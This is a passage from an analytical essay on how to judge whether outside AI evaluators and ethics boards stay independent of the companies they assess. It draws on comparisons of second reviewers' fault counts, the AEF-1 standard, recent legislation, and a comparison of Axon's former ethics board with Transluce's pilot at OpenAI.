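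An advisor should also have no exclusive tie to the company and no expectation of a job there. The FDA votes are the main evidence on exclusive ties. To identify such ties, an observer would need a list of the advisor's clients and advisory seats, with the share of income from each, since a token contract with a competitor would otherwise hide an exclusive tie. Job prospects are harder to observe because the company and the advisor may discuss them in private. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator whom the company offers a job at four times his salary while he is assessing it. He has no formal tie to the company when he signs the report. Evaluators could disclose job talks during an assessment and agree not to join the company for a year or two afterwards. A later move would still not prove that they had been lenient, just as it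 did not for the telecommunications official.

The last sign is whether departing advisors explain themselves. An observer can count how many members left before their terms ended and how many gave reasons in their own words, and check whether their contracts allowed them to. Nine members of Axon's board gave a joint explanation when they resigned, while OpenAI's page about its council simply stopped listing Andrew Przybylski. An unexplained departure may mean only that the member was busy, and the members of a board with no resignations may be either content or indifferent. A company can also avoid an awkward departure by waiting for a critic's term to expire, so it should record who wanted to stay and was not reappointed. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) recommends requiring a special majority and a serious reason to remove a member, and never accepting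 the member's opinion on a substantive question as that reason.

### When criticism falls

A drop in criticism is an ambiguous sign because a company that takes advice should eventually give its advisors less to criticise. Factory auditors' lists of violations got shorter with each visit, probably in part because the factories had fixed problems. A second reviewer can help tell whether the company has improved or the advisor has softened.

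Suppose an evaluator finds 12 faults in a company's safeguards in the first year. A second reviewer, who has not seen the first report, examines the same safeguards and finds 10 faults, 8 of which the first evaluator also found. The first evaluator therefore caught 80 per cent of the faults the second one found. If that is typical, its 12 faults imply a total of about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. By the third year the first evaluator reports only 6 faults, and the second reviewer's results could point in either direction:

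| | First evaluator | Second reviewer | Found by both | Share of second reviewer's faults that the first caught | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 12 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 15 |
| Year three, if conduct improved | 6 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 7 or 8 |
| Year three, if the evaluator softened | 6 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 20 |

The first evaluator's own reports are equally short in both versions of year three. Only the comparison shows that the faults roughly halved in one case and increased in the other. With numbers this small, one more or one fewer shared fault would change the estimates considerably, so several comparisons would be better than one. A low catch rate could also mean that the first evaluator had become careless or had too little time.

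The method works only if the two reviewers are independent of each other. If both use the same tests, both will miss the same faults, and the first reviewer will look better than it is. The problem is worst when the second reviewer only reruns the company's own tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) includes confirming a developer's claims and adding independent methods among the uses of outside assessment, but only adding independent methods would reveal a flaw in the developer's method.

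Social ties between evaluators can weaken the comparison too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that a METR board member was previously a founding advisor at Transluce. OpenAI has invited both organisations in. Someone outside their circle would be a better choice to check either one's work, though this tie is not evidence that either would cover for the other.

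The first evaluator should not know which of its assessments will get a second review. In Gujarat, the auditors knew only that someone might repeat any of their readings. Kalkar and colleagues want an oversight body to pick some evaluations for review at random, along with the most consequential ones and those that attract credible complaints. A complete surprise would be difficult at an AI company, which has to clear visitors and protect its models. But the oversight body could clear several reviewers in advance and choose among them shortly before the review. The company would also have to keep the exact version of the model that the first evaluator tested, since an updated model might have different faults.

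Forensic laboratories sometimes test their staff by mixing simulated cases with real ones. Someone could similarly test an AI evaluator with a model that has a planted fault. An evaluator who missed the fault would have a problem with skill or effort, but finding it and leaving it out of the report would be more serious.

Criticism may also fall because the company has learned what is on the test. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' results on them with those on its other tasks. If a model improved only on the tasks others had seen, the improvement would probably not be real.

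### How published standards compare

The best-known standard for AI evaluators is *AEF-1*, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Its main headings, as SecureBio applies them, cover sufficient access, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's control of its own analysis, open methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. Evaluators must publish a conflict-of-interest policy. Anyone who directly holds shares in a company, or whose immediate family does, should not help evaluate it.

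*AEF-1* is strongest on publication and financial ties. Bak-Coleman objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators. These are real gaps, but Bak-Coleman goes too far in saying that the standard gives an appearance of independence to "clearly captured evaluations". A fictional evaluator can show that a rule has a loophole, but accusing real evaluators of capture would require the evidence that Carpenter and Moss ask for. Any code for evaluators is also limited, because a company could ignore every finding even if the evaluator followed the code perfectly.

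Evaluators wrote *AEF-1* as a standard for themselves. Transluce founded the forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and SecureBio helped to draft the standard. They know the practical problems better than most legislators, but they also have to follow whatever rules they choose. The forum's later letter on embedded evaluators is stricter in one respect, since it rules out evaluators with other significant business with the company. Accenture would seem to fail that condition at Anthropic. The letter would also encourage evaluators to publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees, so that outsiders could compare them.

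Schuett and colleagues focus on how to design ethics boards, so their paper is most useful on appointment, removal and information. They suggest that a special committee choose the first members and the board itself choose later ones, because a company that keeps making appointments can gradually change the board's direction. They also advise boards to cross-check what managers tell them, partly through trusted employees. They think boards with binding powers would probably be more effective, but that few companies would agree to create them. The paper also describes a danger that none of the eight signs would reveal. If a company's safety teams come to rely on the board, they may check risks less carefully, and a part-time board may be unable to compensate.

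Proposals from 2026 pay more attention to the system around the evaluator. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarises a paper by Brundage and colleagues that sets out eight principles for audits, including independence, access to information and continuous monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a single body to accredit and fund evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues would have separately governed bodies handle accreditation and payment, and would bar evaluators from selling the companies advice on fixing the problems they find.

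Legislators have begun to adopt some of these ideas. Kalkar and colleagues list an Illinois law of July 2026 that will require large developers to have annual audits by financially independent auditors from 2028. California's new scheme designates evaluators but does not require companies to use them. Connecticut's pilot scheme lets companies that pass verification use it as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives them another reason to want a lenient verifier. A federal draft would shield evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. That might encourage honest evaluators to publish legally risky findings, but it would also reduce the penalty for careless approval. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

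### Axon's board and Transluce's pilot

The signs are fairly clear for Axon's ethics board, which has ended, but it is too early to tell much from them about Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI, which is just starting.

| Sign | Axon's board, 2018 to 2022 | Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Costly advice followed | Yes on face recognition; no on the Taser drone until the public outcry | Too early |
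| Consulted before the decision | Yes on the police drone pilot; no on drones in schools | Unknown |
| Written reasons for refusal | Unknown | Transluce will publish refused requests; whether OpenAI must give reasons is unknown |
| Unwelcome findings published | Yes, in the board's own reports | Allowed for released models, subject to redaction; barred for internal-only ones |
| Access kept after criticism | Yes after 2019; Axon bypassed the board after the 2022 vote | Unknown until after the first report |
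| Appointment and payment outside company control | No | No fee, but OpenAI approves the staff |
| No exclusive ties or expected jobs | Unknown | Donations from staff of two rival developers; job prospects unknown |
| Resignations explained | Yes, by nine members | None so far |

Axon controlled both appointments to the board and its members' pay. Schuett and colleagues report that members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each official meeting they attended. There were two such meetings a year, so a member who went to both earned $15,000, probably too little to buy a law professor's loyalty. Axon's control made the board look vulnerable to capture, yet the board voted against the drone, and most of its members resigned in public. The signs suggest that Axon was accountable to the board on some issues but not others, with little indication of capture.

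So far, outsiders can judge only Transluce's terms, which are better than Axon's on payment and worse on publication. Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, and it will describe the conditions of the pilot using *AEF-1*. The larger assessment planned for early 2027 should be more revealing. If Transluce publishes a blunt report and OpenAI then grants the broader access they have discussed, that would be good evidence that an evaluator can criticize a developer without losing its place. If the follow-up is scaled back or never happens, Transluce's published list of requests and refusals should help outsiders work out why.
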